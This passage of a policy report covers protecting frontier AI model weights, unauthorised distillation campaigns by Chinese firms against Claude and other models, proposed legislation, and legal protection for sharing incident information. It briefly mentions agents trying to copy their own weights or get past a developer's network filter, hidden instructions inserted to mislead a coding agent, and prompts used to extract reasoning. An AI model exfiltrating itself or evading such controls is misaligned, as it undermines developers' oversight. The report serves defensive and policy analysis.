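Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An intruder who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to create a protected area that shields the weights from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

The newest AI chips support this, but Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet used it at the scale of frontier training. They expected the largest data centres to contain millions of chips within a few years. They proposed that government fund large trials and bigger versions of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that could protect weights in a chip's memory.

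#### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about 93 days.

A text service needs little outbound bandwidth. A connection of one megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, or roughly 20,000 English words, every second. That is enough to send 20 words a second to each of a thousand customers. If a thief could use only a tenth of the connection without disrupting the service, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take about two and a half years. Images and video need much more bandwidth, so a limit protects a text service better than one that also delivers those.

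A thief with ten such connections would finish in just over nine days, so the developer has to limit the total data leaving the system across all connections. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve every figure in the calculation. A limit on outgoing data also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft while it is under way. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and such an intruder could easily wait 93 days. Developers therefore need alarms that detect unusual transfers and staff who have the authority to cut the connection. The same measures would catch an agent trying to copy its own weights. NSA (2026) lists the unauthorised movement of sensitive data among the things an agent may do in a control incident.

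#### Insider-risk programmes and attack tests

An insider-risk programme limits what employees can access and looks for suspicious behaviour. Staff who work with the weights know that the company monitors them, and all employees have a way to report concerns. These measures also help against outsiders, because a hacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop looks much like the engineer. Some AI companies have reportedly begun vetting staff, but Mitch and colleagues found few details about it.

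In an attack test, hired experts try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code. The team should also test what a dishonest employee could do. Giving the team this much help is reasonable because a real spy may have studied the system for longer than the engineers who built it.

Many of these defences still lack agreed standards. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for confidential computing, monitoring how people use the weights, limiting outgoing data, or regularly testing defences by trying to steal the weights. NIST could write such standards, although it would have to move faster than usual to keep up with the industry.

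### What only government can add

A company can buy locks and chips and hire testers, but it cannot run its own intelligence service, whereas the government can tell it which foreign agency is interested in it and how that agency usually works. One industry expert complained to Mitch and colleagues that officials share too much technical data that companies could get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. The researchers suggested clearly including threats to AI companies in the framework that sets priorities for American intelligence collection. This would give counter-intelligence officers more reason to look for spies before those spies reach a company.

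Government agencies can also check people against records that employers cannot see. A full security clearance is the most thorough option, but only American citizens can get one, and AI research depends heavily on foreign-born scientists. A lighter check could cover foreigners too. The developer would submit the names of people in sensitive roles, and an agency would report only whether it had found ties to a foreign intelligence service, terrorism or serious crime. A similar programme for chemical plants, which has since expired, identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

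An innocent researcher can lose a job because a background check relied on old or incomplete records. A check for foreign ties will also miss an employee who might steal weights simply because they need money. The agency that handles clearances already had a large backlog in 2025.

Government attack teams can imitate foreign states more realistically than commercial teams can, because some use classified intelligence about those states' methods. They can also run longer tests. One CISA team spent eight months testing a federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. But government teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in 2025.

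Developers may not want their security tested. Mitch and colleagues expected companies to worry that a test would reveal weaknesses and bring more government scrutiny, and the dispute over Fable 5 has probably strengthened that worry. A gentler start would be a joint exercise in which the company's defenders watch the attackers work and see what they missed.

#### The NSA's centre and CAISSI

The NSA founded its AI Security Center in September 2023, after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, SecurityWeek reported. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said the centre would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, according to Breaking Defense. The Super Intelligence Security Center, which co-wrote the October practices, appears to be the same centre under a new name.

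In 2025 the centre offered defence contractors free services, including threat intelligence, attack tests and advice on good practice, so a frontier developer without defence work might not qualify. Mitch and colleagues recommended extending free government attack tests to all American frontier developers.

In May 2026 the centre was also to provide most of the technical expertise for a task force putting commercial models on top-secret networks. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The NSA is thus becoming a customer and examiner of the companies it helps to protect. These roles could make its advice better informed, but companies may hesitate to reveal weaknesses to an agency that also judges their models.

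In September 2025, NIST said that CAISSI, then called CAISI, had specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity and had been helping developers protect their technology for a year. A developer that wants to know whether its interfaces leak information about the model could reasonably ask CAISSI. But CAISSI is not an intelligence agency, so a developer that fears a foreign spy would do better to start with the FBI or the NSA.

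### Four ways to raise the standard

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in seven other settings, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design four models for AI security rules. The last two rows of the table give their own ratings.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
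|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All developers above a risk threshold | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that join | Developers that accept help |
| Who checks | A federal regulator | Accredited outside assessors | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Nobody in particular |
| Penalty for failure | Fines, suspension of operations, publicity | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate, publicity | None beyond the market's |
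| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low | Low |

The enforced regime would need an act of Congress. In the illustrative version, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to withstand attacks by states, and government teams would test their defenses. Fines for the worst failures would begin at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. The regime could slow research, and the regulator would struggle to hire people who understand the technology. Companies might also do only what the rules require.

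Authorisation for federal use could begin sooner, because it would rely on existing purchasing rules. Agencies already reach some commercial models through approved cloud services, but the developer doesn't have to apply the same controls where it builds the model. Authorisation would close that gap. Agencies could use a model for personnel records if its developer met a level between SL1 and SL3, but secret intelligence would require SL5. SL5 looks very hard to meet, because a standard for it is still being developed.

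Certification by a consortium of AI companies would draw on the members' own engineers, who know which security measures work. But members could leave if the rules became too strict. The industry bodies that set security rules for electricity grids and payment cards depend on powers authorised by government, which the consortium would not have.

In late 2026, the United States is closest to self-regulation with government help. According to Mitch and colleagues, officials should favour enforcement if they expect catastrophic harm from stolen models, and something lighter if they do not. Another argument for covering every frontier developer is that a thief who wants a powerful model can choose the worst-protected of several similar ones, so strict rules for half the industry may only change which company is targeted. Mandatory independent tests at about SL3, with government help for companies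 trying to reach SL4, would address this without demanding defences that nobody yet knows how to build at full scale.

### What security costs

A researcher who needs two approvals before each experiment will run fewer experiments. Limits on outgoing data can also interfere with training. A developer that has to move the same trillion-parameter model between two data centres cannot wait 93 days, so it needs a fast private link, which it must also guard. Work on smaller models can have fewer restrictions, because a thief would gain less from them.

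The trade-off is sharper at the top levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings for running finished models behind strict partitions and one-way data links. RAND believes developers could build them now with proven technology. However, these data centers would have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not for ordinary products or research.

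Developers can also use security as an excuse to keep independent testers out. Most testers do not need a copy of the weights, because they can test a model, including a version without safeguards, through the developer's interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need deeper access, but they could work on the developer's premises under the same monitoring as its staff.

Weights are harder to protect when the user is a government. An agency with secret data may insist on running the model on its own network, where the developer cannot see the questions. That requires another copy of the weights, outside the developer's control. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among its examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. A developer could therefore reasonably ask for the results of an attack test before handing over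 the copy.

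## Detecting and countering unauthorised distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy much of what a model does without having its weights, by asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the practice is unauthorised only when it breaches the terms on which a developer sells access. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and three federal agencies accused Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation on a very large scale.

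### The ordinary technique

Developers use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" that costs less to run, answers faster and can work on a customer's own device, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). Engineers who own the teacher can inspect its internals, which lets them compare the two models closely.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose the text so far is "The pump is", and the teacher gives 70 per cent to "running", 20 per cent to "off" and 10 per cent to "leaking". The student gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Engineers measure the mismatch with a number called the loss:

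loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The loss in this example is 0.89. It would fall to its minimum, 0.80, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this for a very large number of words.

An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher wrote. The loss for each word then simplifies to −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's word, so the student learns that the teacher wrote "running" but not that "off" was the second most likely word. The outsider can make up for this by collecting many more answers.

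### Copying through a public service

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but companies in China can go through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

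The company then sends questions aimed at the abilities it wants, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for training, and developers usually hide most of it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces plausible reasoning, though not necessarily the reasoning Claude had followed.

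The Forum describes several other methods:

- The teacher criticises the student's reasoning and suggests improvements.
- The teacher grades answers and explains its criteria. The grades can then guide reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.
- A third model tries to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the third model fails.

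In unauthorised distillation, the provider sends out the model's answers itself, believing it is serving a customer. The distiller does not need to break in or take the weights. Limits on outgoing data are therefore little use against distillation, since the service is supposed to send out answers.

### What the student inherits

According to the Forum, the result of distillation depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* describes Stanford's Alpaca model as an early demonstration that the approach works.

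It is less clear how good the copies are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But according to the Washington Examiner's account of the same memo, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. Both could be true if the copies do well on popular benchmarks and worse on other tasks.

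To measure how much of the improvement comes from the teacher model, engineers could train two versions of the same student model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare them. Neither Anthropic's report nor the Forum's brief contains such a controlled test.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June that a student model acquires its teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, gave no measurements, but the claim is plausible. Distillation does not copy the teacher's classifiers, and neither does stealing the weights. Someone distilling a model also asks it mainly about subjects such as coding and mathematics, and can discard any refusals before training the student.

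However, the copier can add its own safeguards. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek evidently can shape what its models will discuss. The danger is greatest if a developer publishes a student model's weights. The foreign group in the pump controller case could then download a model that writes the same attack code, without a jailbreak or a theft.

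### The campaigns that American companies reported

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, weeks after the Chinese company drew worldwide attention with a cheap, capable model, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports.

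Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it described campaigns by three companies.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude | Over 150,000 | Over 3.4 million | Over 13 million |
| Main targets | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | Agents, coding, computer vision | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Evidence of who was responsible | Data attached to the requests, traced to particular researchers | Data that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Data on the requests and the networks, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

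In total, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. It did not say how long the accounts were active. Over three months, 670 exchanges would be about seven a day, fewer than many programmers send. A rule that flags only very busy accounts would have missed an account like that.

The average covers large differences between the companies, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged between about 3,400 and 17,000 requests each. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

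Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was under way. When it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly good evidence that somebody was managing the accounts together, since thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch so abruptly.

Anthropic said in a later report that it had disrupted further attacks by seven laboratories based in China, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

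### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

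The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that StepFun had used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding ability of its Step 4. They said MiniMax had inserted hidden instructions to tell Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

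Some of the details deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would normally count as authorised distillation.

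The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation forms the core of these companies' development, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Billions of distilled tokens would be a small part of the trillions that a large model learns from in the first stage of training. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason and write code. Distillation would then be an important shortcut, but the companies would still need chips, engineers and data from elsewhere.

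| Claim | Basis | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic's count from its own records | An outside auditor with access to the records |
| The accounts worked for particular companies | Inference from network addresses, request data and payment methods, partly confirmed by other firms | The same records and those of the resellers |
| The companies trained models on the answers | Inference from the pattern and timing of the questions | The companies' training data |
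| Distillation is the core of their development | The agencies' inference from scale and sophistication | Models trained with and without the answers |
| The Chinese government probably knew | The agencies' judgement | Intelligence that the agencies are unlikely to publish |

The evidence that someone ran coordinated campaigns against Claude seems strong, and the evidence identifying the companies seems fairly strong. But the accusers have interests of their own. The Decoder reports an official estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue a year. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as another reason for them. An independent auditor could check Anthropic's records without publishing customers' conversations or the company's methods for detecting copying.

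### China's reply

China's commerce ministry denied the September allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro. The foreign ministry asked Washington to stop making false accusations. China also described distillation as a common industry technique, Financial Express reported. It threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

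The counter-accusation has some basis. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from Claude. Pointing out that distillation is common does not answer the charge that the companies used thousands of false accounts to do it. The accused companies could rebut the more specific claims by letting an outside expert examine where their training data came from.

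### Finding a campaign

A single request rarely reveals that someone is trying to copy a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

The agencies describe other signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An account may run day and night without the pauses a person would take, or a new subscription may reach its maximum usage almost at once. Groups of accounts may behave alike, and identifying details may suddenly change. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, since a legitimate company's automated software also runs at night, for example.

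Copiers can hide these patterns by dividing their requests among several providers. Suppose a company wants three million answers about coding. It splits its requests evenly among three developers' models and reaches each model by three routes: the developer's own service, a cloud platform, and an aggregator that sells access to many companies' models. Each of the nine routes carries about 333,000 requests. With 500 accounts on each route, every account sends about 670 requests, the same as the average in Anthropic's figures.

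Each developer would see only a third of the campaign, and might not recognise that third as one operation. Aggregators automatically obscure details about the user, according to the agencies, and some copiers switch to another route when a provider blocks them. But if the three developers compared network addresses, payment details and the wording of repeated prompts, they might find that one group controlled all the accounts.

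#### Exchanges through the Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in 2026 to detect unauthorised distillation, according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder summarised. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* does not include distillation among its examples, but distillation fits the "threats" category of the members' 2025 agreement. Anthropic said it had also shared indicators with cloud providers and the authorities, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

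The agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, a wider group than the Forum's agreement covers. In June the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of them run large cloud platforms, but no aggregator was a member, and neither was xAI, whose Grok models the agencies list among the targets.

Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law. A House committee report and a draft of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act encouraged an information-sharing centre with government help, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* in The Straits Times. In July four members of Congress introduced a separate bill that would let developers and security researchers share more about distillation and other threats,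 the Office of Rep. George Whitesides announced in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*.

### How providers respond

The resellers can open new accounts when old ones are banned, so Anthropic has strengthened its identity checks for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which false accounts exploited most often. It has also built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and tools to find coordinated groups of accounts.

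Providers can also make answers less useful for training. The agencies suggest shortening the reasoning shown to suspected copiers, varying the style of answers, or reaching a correct answer in different ways. A provider can switch a suspect to a weaker model without saying so. If it confirms that an account is copying, it can secretly alter the answers.

It makes sense to alter a copier's answers secretly, because a copier who knew would open a new account at once. But secrecy can harm innocent customers, who may not realise that they are getting worse answers. Suppose a provider has five million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 copiers' accounts and nearly 50,000 legitimate ones, so about seven in ten flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. A provider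 should therefore alter answers only in confirmed cases, and give customers a way to ask whether it has restricted their accounts.

These defences may not last either. The agencies report that some copiers run quality checks to detect altered answers. A copier can also ask the same question from several accounts and compare the results. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter distillation because they do not change the incentives for it. It also argues that governments may need broader policy tools.

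### Purchased conversations

Some copiers obtain a model's outputs without opening an account. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that foreign companies have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models.

Account monitoring would not reveal distillation from resold conversations. If a software company paid for Claude, used it for ordinary work, stored the conversations and later sold them, Anthropic would see only a normal customer at normal hours. Altering Claude's answers would not help either, because Anthropic would have to give worse answers to everyone.

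Buyers of logs cannot choose the questions or use the teacher model to grade the student model's work, and many of the conversations will be repetitive or useless. But a large collection of real programming sessions could still be excellent training material, because it shows how a model handles the problems people bring to it.

Providers could forbid customers and resellers to sell logs of conversations with their models, and investigate companies that offer them for sale. The logs may contain personal data or business secrets, so customers have their own reasons to object to the trade. A provider might also plant unusual but harmless phrases in its model's answers and look for them in other companies' models. But this would reveal the copying only after the other model had been trained, and a careful buyer might filter the phrases out.

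### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), applies to American-owned models whose weights are not public. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the questioning does at least one of the following:

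- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses false or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the answers to develop another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the questions from their volume, timing and focus, from coordination between accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence to identify who was copying its models.

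The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and the resellers who supply them with accounts. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update them annually for three years. A service would not count as an illegal reseller just because it hides users' locations so people in places like China can speak freely online.

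FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that the bill would create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions. It would also allow the government to put them on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Z.AI has been on that list since January 2025, under its earlier name of Zhipu. The listing may have made chips harder for it to get, but by the agencies' account it still distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

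The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*) by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News). Neither chamber appears to have passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen argued that keeping new technology from foreign rivals would give the United States more time to develop its models safely.

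The original definition does not cover purchased conversations, because all three conditions concern querying the model and the buyer of a log has not queried it. The legitimate user who did may have broken no rule at the time. Congress would probably have to cover the sale or purchase of logs separately.

### Are a model's answers protected?

One argument for a new law is that existing ones may not be enough. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, believes the main federal laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate against industrial-scale extraction.

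The computer fraud law is aimed at people who enter a system without permission. False accounts help prosecutors make that case, but it is much weaker against a customer who signed up honestly and only broke the rules on using the answers. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, so a provider would struggle to claim protection for answers it has sold to customers. It has a better argument for the model's hidden reasoning. A copier could reply that it was reverse engineering the model, which federal trade secret law generally permits.

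Copyright may not help providers either. American law requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model may not be protected by copyright. Some providers also give the customer any rights in the answers.

A provider can still ban distillation in its contract terms and sue a customer who breaks the ban. But the contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the provider may be unable to sue someone who bought a log of the model's outputs. A judgment against a company in China that used a reseller and a false name would also be hard to enforce.

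In its report, the House committee urged the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage and called for cases to be referred to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. H.R. 8283 would largely avoid the dispute over ownership, because the government could impose sanctions without first proving in court that a model's answer is somebody's property. But the bill's definition of an attack would still rely heavily on private contracts, so a developer could change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation criticises this reliance on contracts.

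### Training on other people's work

American developers also built their models on other people's work. Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and web articles collected without permission. Critics find it hard to sympathise when the same companies complain that others train on their models' answers.

The objection weakens the developers' claim to ownership, because a company that defends training on an author's book as fair use will struggle to explain why training on its model's answers is theft. It weakens the complaint about false accounts less, because a company can object to fraud whatever one thinks of its own training data. It doesn't affect the security argument, since a distilled model that helps with cyberattacks is equally dangerous whether or not the original model was trained on pirated books.

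### The effect on open research

Researchers also train models on other models' answers, and they may question a model thousands of times to study its failures. For example, a safety team might collect harmful answers to train a classifier that blocks them. Under the original text of H.R. 8283, such training is exempt only if the model owner's terms allow it or the owner gives permission. The owner would therefore have considerable power to decide which research is legitimate, including research that might embarrass it.

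The definition of an "entity of concern" excludes American researchers but covers any foreign person or organisation that carries out an extraction attack, wherever they are based. If a university team in Toronto trained a small model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms, it could fall under the same definition as DeepSeek. The government might never impose sanctions on such a team, but the possibility could lead a university's lawyers to stop the project.

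The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) relayed several proposed changes to a US bill against AI model theft in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Congress could require evidence of both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before a company is listed, explicitly protect open-source development and safety research, and publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company. Otherwise, officials might rely too heavily on accusations from AI companies that compete with the accused.

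Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST should include academic researchers, since a definition written only with the developers would probably favour broad restrictions. If the definition required account fraud, it would protect a researcher who uses an honest account, but it would not cover a company that buys millions of genuine conversations. A separate rule against trading in conversation logs could cover those purchases without treating every breach of a provider's terms as an attack.

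## Legal protection for those who share information

Others can use a candid account of an incident against the developer that wrote it. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same details that help an engineer prevent the next incident, such as which safeguards fell short and when the company found out. A competitor might learn from it how the developer tests its models. Investors may read the account too. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and shareholders sometimes sue when a company has played down a serious risk.

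Concealing an incident can therefore cost a developer less than reporting it. Suppose a developer expects a reported incident to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it conceals the incident, it expects a 10 per cent chance of being found out, which would cost it $50 million, so the expected cost of concealment is $5 million. A $1 million fine for concealment, the most that the new state laws allow for a first violation, would raise this only to $5.1 million.

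A government can encourage reporting by making it less risky or by making concealment riskier. American federal law has mostly tried to make reporting less risky, mainly for information about cyberattacks.

### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A *defensive measure* is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks a malicious server. The Act also lets companies monitor their own systems for security purposes. According to CNA, industry values this because such monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

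| Risk to the company | Protection under the 2015 Act | Position outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law, when competitors exchange information | An exemption for sharing threat information, but not for price-fixing, boycotts or swapping customer lists | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to be a problem |
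| Civil lawsuits | Nobody can sue over the monitoring or the sharing itself | A contract can limit claims, but only between those who signed it |
| Use by regulators | Officials may not use the information to regulate or penalise a company's lawful activities | Each agency decides |
| Public-records requests | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | Federal agencies can withhold confidential business information, but a requester can challenge this in court |
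| Loss of trade secrets | Sharing with the government does not waive legal protection | Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and private recipients can sign confidentiality agreements |
| Privacy law | The company may share once it has removed personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat | Communications and data protection laws apply in full |

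The protection from lawsuits covers the act of sharing, not the security failure. If a bank shares the address of a server used to steal its customers' passwords, the customers cannot sue the bank for sharing the address. They can still sue over the theft and use other evidence to show that the bank neglected its security. Prosecutors can use shared indicators in some cases, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

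A company that sends indicators to the federal government electronically must also generally use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to be protected from lawsuits. The October practices invite developers to report control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA. A developer that reports only to those two could lose the protection, even if its report contains nothing but ordinary indicators.

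#### Lapses and extensions

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*), including once during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

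A longer renewal has wide support but no clear path through the Senate. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version because a vote to begin debate failed in July for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

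Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires, but anything they share during a gap is unprotected. A company's lawyers therefore have to decide every few months whether its engineers may keep sending warnings. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that short-term renewals are counterproductive for this reason among others.

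Some experts doubt that the Act achieves much. The Internet Governance Project's *defending cyberspace rethinking cybersecurity production in the frontier era* (2026) describes a "stark mismatch" between Washington's enthusiasm for the Act and how sharing works in practice, and particularly criticises the government's automated system for exchanging indicators. In 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through that system had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The decline is weaker evidence against the Act's legal protections, which also cover exchanges between private companies and through ISACs.

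### Which AI information the Act covers

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Congress wrote this definition with hackers in mind, and it fits some kinds of AI information much better than others.

The flaw in the pump controller is clearly a security vulnerability. The attack code that the model wrote is probably an indicator too, because it shows how to exploit the flaw. It is less certain that the Act covers the finding that the model can produce such code in three of ten attempts, because this describes an ability that nobody has yet used to threaten a system. If the testers found instead that the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the Act would not protect their report, because no computer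 would be at risk.

The same problem affects jailbreaks. The Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system, but a safeguard that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens protects people. Two researchers who report the same jailbreak could therefore have different legal protection, depending on whether they had used it to ask about hacking pump controls or about pathogens.

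The definition of a threat also covers only some control incidents. The Hugging Face attack qualifies because it was an unauthorised intrusion and the definition does not require a human attacker. An agent's blocked attempt to get past its developer's network filter probably qualifies too, because it reveals a way of defeating a security control. The 20 visa applications and the false homicide tip probably do not, since neither was an attempt to harm the security of a system.

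Even when the Act applies, it protects only the information needed to describe the threat. An agent's network traffic would normally qualify, but an engineer's explanation that managers had postponed repairing the filter to finish a test sooner might not. Yet other developers could learn more from the explanation than from the traffic.

Distillation is harder still to fit within the Act, which excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. Using thousands of false accounts goes well beyond that, but a provider would still have to argue that the copier had harmed a system's security or confidentiality by obtaining answers the provider had sold. The antitrust exemption is also awkward to apply. Comparing account details to find a distillation campaign might amount to exchanging customer lists, and if developers then agreed to cut off the same reseller, the reseller could call it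 a boycott. This helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum wants clearer guidance from Congress.

MeriTalk reports that the House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. But defining AI would not make a biological finding a cyber threat indicator. To protect the sharing of such findings, Congress would have to add them to the list of information that companies may share.

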